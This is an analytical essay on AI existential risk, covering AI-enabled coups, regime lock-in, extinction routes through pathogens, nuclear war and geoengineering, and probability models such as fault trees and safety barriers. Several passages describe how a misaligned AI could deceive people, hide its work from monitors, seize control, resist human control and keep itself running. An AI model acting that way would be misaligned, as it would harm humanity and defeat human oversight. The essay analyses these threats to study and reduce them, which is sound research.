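An AI system that reliably did what its operator wanted would remove the danger in Carlsmith's model, which comes from unintended power-seeking. In a coup, the same reliability helps the plotters, because soldiers may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives, while a perfectly obedient machine would not.

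Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk of a coup. As an invented example, suppose misaligned AI would bring a 20 percent risk of a takeover, and aligned AI would bring a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic coup. If the chance of solving alignment rises from 50 to 90 percent, the takeover risk falls from 10 to 2 percent and the coup risk rises from 5 to 9 percent. The total risk falls from 15 to 11 percent, so alignment work is still worthwhile, but coups account for most of the remaining risk.

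This assumes that an aligned system obeys its operator whatever the order. Developers could instead train systems to refuse orders that would help someone take power illegally, as a soldier should. Anthropic takes this approach in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, and applies it to requests from Anthropic itself. A system can refuse to help with a coup without resisting retraining or shutdown, so refusal need not make it uncontrollable. But the plotters can then retrain it, unless retraining requires the agreement of people outside the plot. The law may also be unclear in the cases that matter, such as when a president declares an emergency and a court disagrees.

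Human coups and AI takeovers can also make each other easier. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone attempting such a coup must trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily have other people check what the systems are doing. If the systems were secretly misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

### Who would look after the machines?

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* argues that a ruler who automates will still depend on people, because AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't judge the engineers' work. The article calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Engineers who run a surveillance system influence what the ruler sees, so they could side with a rival and delay warnings. Russia already treats its technical workers as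 hard to replace. When many fled in 2022, the government offered technical workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

Most autocracies can't build the best AI themselves, so they would also depend on foreign companies. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' largest AI data centre. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler whose police relied on one of those models would have had to manage without it during the shutdown.

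This is a good reason to doubt that today's dictators can buy their way to total control. It is less reassuring about a coup by people who run a leading AI company, since they would already have the engineers and the models. The engineers might also use their position to take power themselves, which would replace one small group with an even smaller one. The argument holds only while AI needs human maintenance. The article predicts that this will last for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who expects AI systems to be fully autonomous soon. *AI-enabled coups* is mainly about systems that can outperform human experts, and these might be able to maintain themselves.

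Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI using military force to overthrow governments, so his scepticism only partly applies to human plotters. A president already has lawful command of an army, while a rogue AI would have to acquire it. The head of an AI company also lacks an army, and would face a government with the means to stop the attempt.

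### From a coup to an existential catastrophe

A seizure of power would be an existential catastrophe only if the new regime controlled the world, or enough of it to shape everyone's future, kept that control permanently, and used it in a way that wasted most of the future's potential value. Most coups do not meet these conditions. A dictatorship in one country can kill and impoverish millions of people while the rest of the world carries on, and it may fall within decades.

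The regime's values therefore matter as much as its strength. A ruler who seized the world and then restored elections would have committed a terrible crime, but the future might still be nearly as good as it would have been otherwise. But people who take power illegally probably have worse values than most, and if their rule were permanent, nobody could correct their mistakes. Even a well-meaning group could permanently entrench moral views as wrong as the belief that slavery was acceptable.

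If a small group seizes power permanently and has bad values, the outcome can be as bad as an AI takeover. Carlsmith's estimate excludes this pathway, so a low probability for his scenario doesn't imply that this one is unlikely.

### Could a regime last forever?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists what has made past institutions unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social changes that favour new values, and rebellion from within. It argues that AGI could deal with all of these. Information passed on by word of mouth changed along the way. Writing helped, but a written constitution can't hold everything its founders meant. An AI system could preserve a founder's values in much more detail and apply them to situations the founder never imagined, and exact digital copies would make any drift detectable. Whole-brain emulation,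 the detailed simulation of a person's brain on a computer, might even preserve the founder's mind.

AI systems could also serve as the police and the army, so a rebellion couldn't recruit human police or soldiers. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and defend such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. They claim that this is feasible, but don't predict that it will happen.

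It takes an extraordinary amount of stability to make a regime permanent. If a regime has a chance h of falling each year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

An ordinary dictatorship with a 2 percent risk of falling each year has about a one in 24,000 chance of lasting 500 years. If AI cut the annual risk to 0.01 percent, the chance of lasting 500 years would rise to 95 percent, but the chance of lasting 100,000 years would still be only about one in 22,000. Even a regime 200 times more stable than an ordinary dictatorship would eventually fall. Lock-in requires the risk to keep falling towards zero, so Finnveden and colleagues' case depends on removing the causes of change, not just weakening them. Nobody knows what the annual risk would be, but someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would be practically zero must also give the regime about a 10 percent chance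 of lasting as long as humanity could.

Succession might be harder to solve than the technical argument suggests. To preserve their values, a dictator must decide exactly what those values are and give up the freedom to change course. They may not care enough about the distant future to do that. If 20 people share power, they must also agree on what to preserve, and each has a reason to cheat the others before the arrangement becomes permanent.

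Rivalry between countries is a more serious obstacle at the start. After a coup in one country, the others, some of them with nuclear weapons, would have strong reasons to act before the new regime became too strong. A reader of *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* noted that an enemy could destroy a state that runs on data centres by destroying the data centres. A regime with a large and growing lead might overcome its rivals anyway. Several automated dictatorships might also agree to leave one another alone, and then rivalry would not protect their people.

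Revolt depends on the regime still needing human work, because workers can then strike and engineers can defect. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from 80,000 Hours, considers permanent totalitarian rule not particularly likely, partly because of such resistance and partly because of technical difficulties. Both obstacles are greatest in the first years after a coup, so a regime that survived those years would be much more likely to last.

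### Published estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Its ranges are wide, and it combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

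More than half of this risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to overcome its own government.

The 23 percent figure covers more than coups, since it includes cases where an autocracy whose ruler is already in power wins the AI race. It also isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe. If there were a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold, and half of such groups would waste most of the future's value, the 23 percent would become a risk of about 6 percent, plus any risk in worlds where the assumptions fail. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related scenario, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions,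 as a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging).

### Proposals for preventing it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures against each risk factor. Developers and governments should set rules about what AI systems may do for their leaders, and build the systems to follow those rules. Independent experts should check the systems for hidden loyalties. Companies should share their strongest systems with several parts of government and society, so that nobody has exclusive access. Governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

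Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the same danger in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he worries that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He considers AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a country's own citizens completely illegitimate, and suggests new laws or even an amendment to the American constitution. But he thinks democracies may use the same tools against foreign autocracies. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's own work for American security agencies could strengthen autocracy at home, and a president who had a tool built for use abroad could also use it domestically.

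In a September 2026 interview with CBS, Amodei said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for companies to build AGI, and that the companies currently decide how much public input to accept.

Measures that restrain companies can make it easier for a government to seize power, and vice versa. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* borrows a framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which freedom survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance or by making private groups more powerful than the state. Giving the president a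 company's best systems would prevent a coup by the company but make one by the president easier. Giving courts, legislators and opposition parties access as well would do more to protect against both.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A rule offers little protection against a head of government who can cancel it, so the people who enforce it need to be able to keep doing so when told to stop.

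## Human extinction by weapons or environmental damage

Humanity would survive a coup and most forms of gradual disempowerment. It would die out only if something killed everyone or left the Earth unable to support human life. The usual candidates are engineered diseases, nuclear war and extreme damage to the climate. A terrorist or a government might use AI to cause one of these, or a misaligned AI might cause one on its own.

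The size of this risk depends on whether AI can help someone cause mass death, whether mass death could become extinction, and whether anyone or anything would try to cause extinction. These questions are separate, but people often treat evidence that a chatbot could help a poisoner as evidence that humanity could die out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, but a disaster that killed eight million people would leave 99.9 percent of humanity alive.

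The same paper classifies the risk from such weapons as deliberate human misuse of an AI system that works competently. An AI that reliably did what its user wanted would therefore still be dangerous if the user intended harm, as it would be in a coup.

### What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Most of the public evidence is about biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

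Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may still have helped a little, since the group that had them did better on four of the five tasks and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

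The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped. They had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Part of the difficulty seems to be turning advice into physical work, since *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models helped beginners substantially on tasks done entirely on a computer.

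The trial doesn't show whether people could carry out a real attack. An attack would be harder than the trial because attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants didn't have to do. But participants used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge its newer models. A model with "CB-1" capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A model with "CB-2" capabilities could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise it would need for a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable model when the card appeared in June, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company calls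 the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Only a small number of trusted partners can use that version. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that block high-risk work in biology.

Anthropic may treat Mythos 5 as having this capability partly as a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. It thinks the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

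These are a company's judgments about its own products. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticizes the finding because it may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and because no third party checked it. The review also estimates that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources.

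The trial and the system cards are compatible because they concern different models and largely different users. Beginners got little measurable help in a laboratory in 2025, while in 2026 Anthropic is most concerned about teams that already have money and skills. Those teams matter more for extinction. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) argues that traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a disease that could overcome both natural barriers and humanity's response, so an attempt to kill everyone would probably need something new. Helping a beginner make a known weapon mainly raises the risk of a terrible but limited attack.

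### From catastrophe to a permanent end

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't. Let C be a particular catastrophe of this kind caused by AI, and let E be the event that humanity dies out, collapses irreversibly or permanently loses its influence. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C),

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three of these endings if the catastrophe happens. Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term, because people could lose control permanently without any disaster.

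The paper gives no probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate why the split is useful. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, Q is 95 percent, and an existential outcome without the catastrophe has a 2 percent chance. The total risk is then 0.5 plus 2, or 2.5 percent. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would reduce the total by 0.25 percentage points. Raising Q to 99 percent, perhaps with food stores and shelters, would reduce it by 0.4 points. Neither change would directly reduce the other 2 percent, which is most of the risk in this example.

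Q has to cover all three endings together. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of irreversible collapse. The chance of avoiding both is 80 percent if the two outcomes never happen together and 90 percent if they always do. Multiplying 90 percent by 90 percent gives 81 percent, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent.

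An argument for extinction has to explain why efforts to stop the process fail, and then why nobody survives or adapts. This is difficult for the same reasons that a collapse would probably leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* points out that every proposed cause requires something that has been very improbable historically or has never happened. This lack of precedent makes extinction hard to predict and hard to rule out, since AI capable of planning an attack that could cause extinction would also be unprecedented.

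### RAND's three routes

"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). It doesn't assess whether an AI would try, and it doesn't count the collapse of society as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

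The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Governments might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might gain unauthorized control of the weapons. But even if someone launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

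The researchers could not rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people, as in Rodriguez's worst case, would still leave far more than the few thousand survivors Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. An attacker might release a deadlier disease, but communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. Someone would then have to find and kill the people in those communities, because a disease released months earlier would not reach them by itself.

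Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if someone produced them on a huge scale and hid this from international monitors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" but describing AI's role in it as unclear.

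The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Without the last of these, the AI might lose its electricity and shut down while some people were still alive. Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four to succeed, but he finds it plausible that someone could build one with them, perhaps unintentionally.

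The report also considers combinations of threats. An attacker who used several methods wouldn't need any one of them to kill nearly everyone, and the survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The research on recovery described earlier gives some reason to expect them to survive such a disaster, but it mostly assumes that nobody is still trying to kill them.

### What RAND's conclusion leaves open

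RAND's finding is strong evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about, but it doesn't provide a probability. Most people would find a 5 percent chance of an AI killing everyone intolerable, even though such a scenario wouldn't be a conclusive extinction threat.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the report gives no reason why an advanced AI would use only these three methods. A commenter fairly asked for an example of another. No one can list every method that a more intelligent system might find, but a critic who can't name any others is asking readers to take a lot on trust.

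The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. People who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest of the population.

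This order of events weakens several of RAND's requirements. An AI that already ruled would control the physical systems it needed and would have little reason to hide. It might not need the objective of killing everyone. According to The Sociable, the report says geoengineering on this scale could not happen unintentionally, because it would require hiding the work from human observers. That reasoning fails if the observers can no longer stop the work. People could then die as a side effect of machine industry, as in Critch's production web.

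An AI that caused human extinction after a takeover would still have to keep itself running without people, and it would first have to take control, which is the disputed part of every takeover model. Carlsmith already counts permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Extinction after a takeover would make the outcome worse for the people alive at the time but may not make it any more permanent. RAND's conclusion is most useful for judging attacks in a world that people still control.

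### How terrorists, states and misaligned AI differ

Few terrorists want to kill everyone, since most are trying to win something for a group of living people. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could lead someone to want human extinction. Some apocalyptic movements think the world must be destroyed so that a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, could also justify ending all human life, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

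The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists' ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities, and they consider the chance of terrorism causing existential harm extremely low in the near to medium term.

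Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly want to end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman find it somewhat reassuring that an attack on this scale would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that nearly all of a group's members would have to share the motive. AI could weaken this safeguard by doing work that would otherwise require a group, much as it could replace a dictator's soldiers.

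Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would try to cause mass death if they could. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year, the annual risk of at least one such attack would be 0.8 percent. AI that made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' central estimate for a laboratory task, would raise this risk to 1.1 percent. AI that made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to nearly 8 percent. Extinction would be far less likely than mass death.

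States have much greater means than terrorists but almost no reason to seek extinction, because their leaders want to survive and have a country to govern. States are more likely to cause mass death by misjudging a crisis. RAND researchers concluded that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight is a further check. If deterrence failed, neither side would have much reason to hunt down the last survivors in neutral countries.

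A misaligned AI might want people out of the way for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give. It doesn't need food or a mild climate, so it could tolerate damage that would kill its human accomplices. But at present it needs people to maintain it.

The likelihood of each physical route to extinction depends on the actor. States are the most likely to start a nuclear war because they own the weapons. Terrorists would have to capture weapons or trick a government into using its own, and an AI would risk destroying the data centres it runs on. According to RAND's analysis, some people would probably survive a nuclear war regardless of who started it.

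Disease suits terrorists better, because it can spread without a large organisation behind it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons capable of causing human extinction that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own. A government that released a disease would risk infecting its own population. An AI couldn't catch the disease, but it would lose the people who maintained its hardware, so a pandemic would be a much better strategy for an AI once robots could do that work.

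Making the Earth uninhabitable would not serve the aims of most terrorists, even if they had the factories to do it. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with its own members, so it needed the planet to stay habitable. So would people who wanted to save other species, and a government would gain nothing from making the planet uninhabitable. An AI that no longer depended on people could do it deliberately or as a by-product of running its own industry. This route therefore depends more than the others on a takeover having already happened.

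Terrorists could also contribute to extinction without being able to cause it alone. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two kinds of attack that could do this. "Spoilers" sabotage humanity's defences against another existential danger, while other attacks have worldwide effects that leave governments unable or unwilling to maintain those defences. Either kind might require only modest abilities, but would lead to extinction only if the other danger arrived while those defences were weakened.

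Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He also supports AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because he doesn't think people should give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. His physical precautions would help against a terrorist, a reckless government or an AI that had not yet taken control, but they would do much less against an AI already in control, which could dismantle the monitoring and produce the gases itself.

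## Combining several pathways in one model

Estimating the total risk from AI requires deciding how the pathways relate to each other. A takeover might end in human extinction, and a coup might follow years of accumulated crises, so adding up separate estimates for each pathway can count the same catastrophe twice.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if every one of several conditions C₁, C₂, … holds. The disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition:

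P(C₁ and C₂ and …) ≤ the smallest P(Cᵢ).

In a disjunctive model, any one of the conditions is enough. The disaster is then at least as likely as the most likely condition, and at most as likely as their sum:

the largest P(Cᵢ) ≤ P(C₁ or C₂ or …) ≤ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + …

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model. Its disjunctive example is a 2022 essay by Soares, who describes several conditions that could each cause a catastrophe. It treats both types as simplifications, since a disaster might require two conditions together or a third one alone:

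D = (C₁ and C₂) or C₃.

The earlier flood example has this form if the town floods either when a storm comes and the levee breaks, or when the upstream dam fails.

Most models of AI risk combine steps that must all happen with steps that can happen in several ways. Carlsmith's argument needs all of its premises to hold, but the misbehaviour of many different systems could make the fourth one true. Soares's routes to disaster are alternatives, but they all require someone to build the AI. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes several ways for an AI to become dangerously capable, several ways to gain autonomy, and several points at which it might turn against humanity.

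A single detailed story can be very unlikely even when the general danger is not. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each step can happen in three independent ways, and each way has a 20 percent chance. A story that specifies one way for each step has a 0.8 percent chance of coming true. But each step has a 49 percent chance of happening in at least one way, so the chance of all three steps happening is about 12 percent.

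### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a whole system, such as a nuclear power plant, could fail. The tree starts with the failure, called the top event, and branches down into its possible causes. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it do, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. AND gates join six conditions:

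- AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed AI" capable of starting this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe, but the OR gates further down make prevention harder. For example, the seed AI could have a new design, imitate part of the human brain, or emulate a whole brain. Whole-brain emulation has its own AND gate, because people would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model, and run the model. If nobody could scan a brain in enough detail, this route would be closed, but the other two would remain open.

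According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts use fault trees to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the top event. One such combination would be successful brain emulation together with one way of meeting each of the other five conditions. A safety measure that stops an event in every combination is worth more than one that stops an event in only a few.

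Barrett and Baum add five interventions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. They draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each event it could influence, because its effect may vary from one event to another. A review board might easily find a large project to imitate the brain but miss an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one.

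A modeler can easily choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then restate this with "and". If each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 75 percent with "or" and 25 percent with "and". Their definition of containment supports "and", since an AI that never becomes superintelligent needs no further containing, and one that does could still be confined.

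In other places they don't know which gate is right, so they write "AND/OR?". For example, people could try to make an AI's goals safe before launch or during its takeoff. If either effort would be enough, the goals end up unsafe only if both fail. If both are needed, the goals end up unsafe if either fails. If each effort has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the risk is 9 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would put the risk at 30 percent. Here, uncertainty about which case applies matters more than a moderate error in either effort's chance of failing.

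The tree covers only takeover by an AI that improves itself. It leaves out coups, gradual disempowerment, accumulated crises and attacks by people using weaker AI. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself, so a peaceful but permanent loss of human control would not count. They include boxes for "other" causes at several points, but these don't help anyone estimate what belongs in them. They assign no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain.

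### Four barriers to destruction

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) begin with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive. Each premise could be false for either of two reasons, which gives four possible barriers to catastrophe.

They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so survival is a much more demanding goal than in Carlsmith's model, which ends in 2070.

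In the "technical plateau" scenario, scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Some researchers argue that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems may delay progress for decades but are unlikely to stop it for millennia. AI systems might also speed progress by improving one another. Catastrophe may not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems with human-level abilities could threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces.

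**Cultural plateau.** Humanity might ban research into more powerful AI. This would require governments to agree that AI is an existential threat, give up its benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. A ban could come from public debate or from AI systems that persuaded people to stop, but Cappelen and colleagues focus mainly on accidents. A larger accident is more likely to cause a ban but less likely to happen. A ban after an accident would also require people to see that AI caused it and that a small repair would not have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars remain legal although they kill more than a million people a year. None of the historical examples shows that a ban could last a thousand years.

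**Alignment.** Powerful AI systems might leave humanity alone, even if they aren't good, because they have no reason to destroy it. But companies want AI workers that advance the company's interests against those of other people, and even an indifferent system could compete with humans for resources or resist human control. Indifference also may not last, because if an AI flew off into space and left humanity in peace, its developers would build a more useful one.

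Through oversight, people might detect and disable every AI system that planned to destroy them. But any such protection depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and would have to work for thousands of years. Over 3,000 years, a 0.01 percent annual chance of destruction adds up to 26 percent, and a 0.1 percent annual chance to 95 percent. AI could help make oversight more reliable, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to outpace safety from time to time. They also think developers would respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one.

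The objection to oversight depends heavily on the length of the period. It would be much weaker if the risk fell quickly enough each year, as the case for a permanent regime requires. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect dangerous periods, but they don't show that these would keep recurring at the same rate for millennia.

### What the barriers imply about the total risk

Humanity is destroyed in this model only if all four barriers fail. Write F₁ to F₄ for the four failures, in the order above. The probability of destruction is

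P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂ and F₃).

If each of the four barriers has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the range with five imaginary people. The table gives the probability each person assigns to a barrier working if the earlier ones have failed.

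| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives each barrier between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working, and report a risk of roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. They write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is about three times the pessimist's.

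They conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 percent. Suppose there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent then requires more than a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight succeeds, because 20 percent times 25 percent is 5 percent. They think the objections to each barrier make that much confidence hard to justify.

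Cappelen and colleagues hope to shift the burden of proof onto people who expect humanity to survive, and asking those people which barrier they are relying on is useful. But the model still treats catastrophe as requiring every barrier to fail, so the multiple-stage fallacy can make its estimate of the risk too low. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the model could include a category for other ways to survive.

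### When safeguards fail together

If one barrier fails, the others may be much more likely to fail too, because the same cause may defeat several of them. An intense race between countries, for example, could prevent a ban, leave little time for alignment research and tempt governments to weaken oversight. Cappelen and colleagues point out that conflict between AI systems and people would make both alignment and oversight harder.

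Suppose there is an even chance that the world is cautious or reckless. In a cautious world each barrier independently fails 20 percent of the time, and in a reckless world each fails 80 percent of the time. Each barrier then has a 50 percent chance of failing overall. But the chance that all four fail is

½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.206,

or about 21 percent, more than three times the 6.25 percent that one would get by multiplying the overall figures. Each failure is evidence that the world is reckless, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50 percent for the first barrier to 68, 76 and 79 percent for the others.

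*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to technical safety methods. If ten methods always failed in the same cases, using all ten would be no safer than using one.

Researchers compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though the overlap varies. Their comparison is theoretical and covers only methods that aim to make systems safe through training and design, not monitoring or tests of finished systems, which might fail under different conditions.

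The value of research on a new method depends partly on whether its failures overlap with those of existing methods. If an existing method fails 10 percent of the time, a new one that also fails 10 percent of the time, but always in the same cases, adds nothing. A new method that fails 40 percent of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce the risk that both fail to 4 percent.

### How pathways overlap

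Overlap has the opposite effect when any one pathway is enough to cause disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent, of a small group permanently seizing power 8 percent, and of humans gradually losing control 5 percent.

| Relationship between the pathways | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10 + 8 + 5 | 23% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 | 21.3% |
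| The smaller two happen only when the takeover also happens | the largest | 10% |

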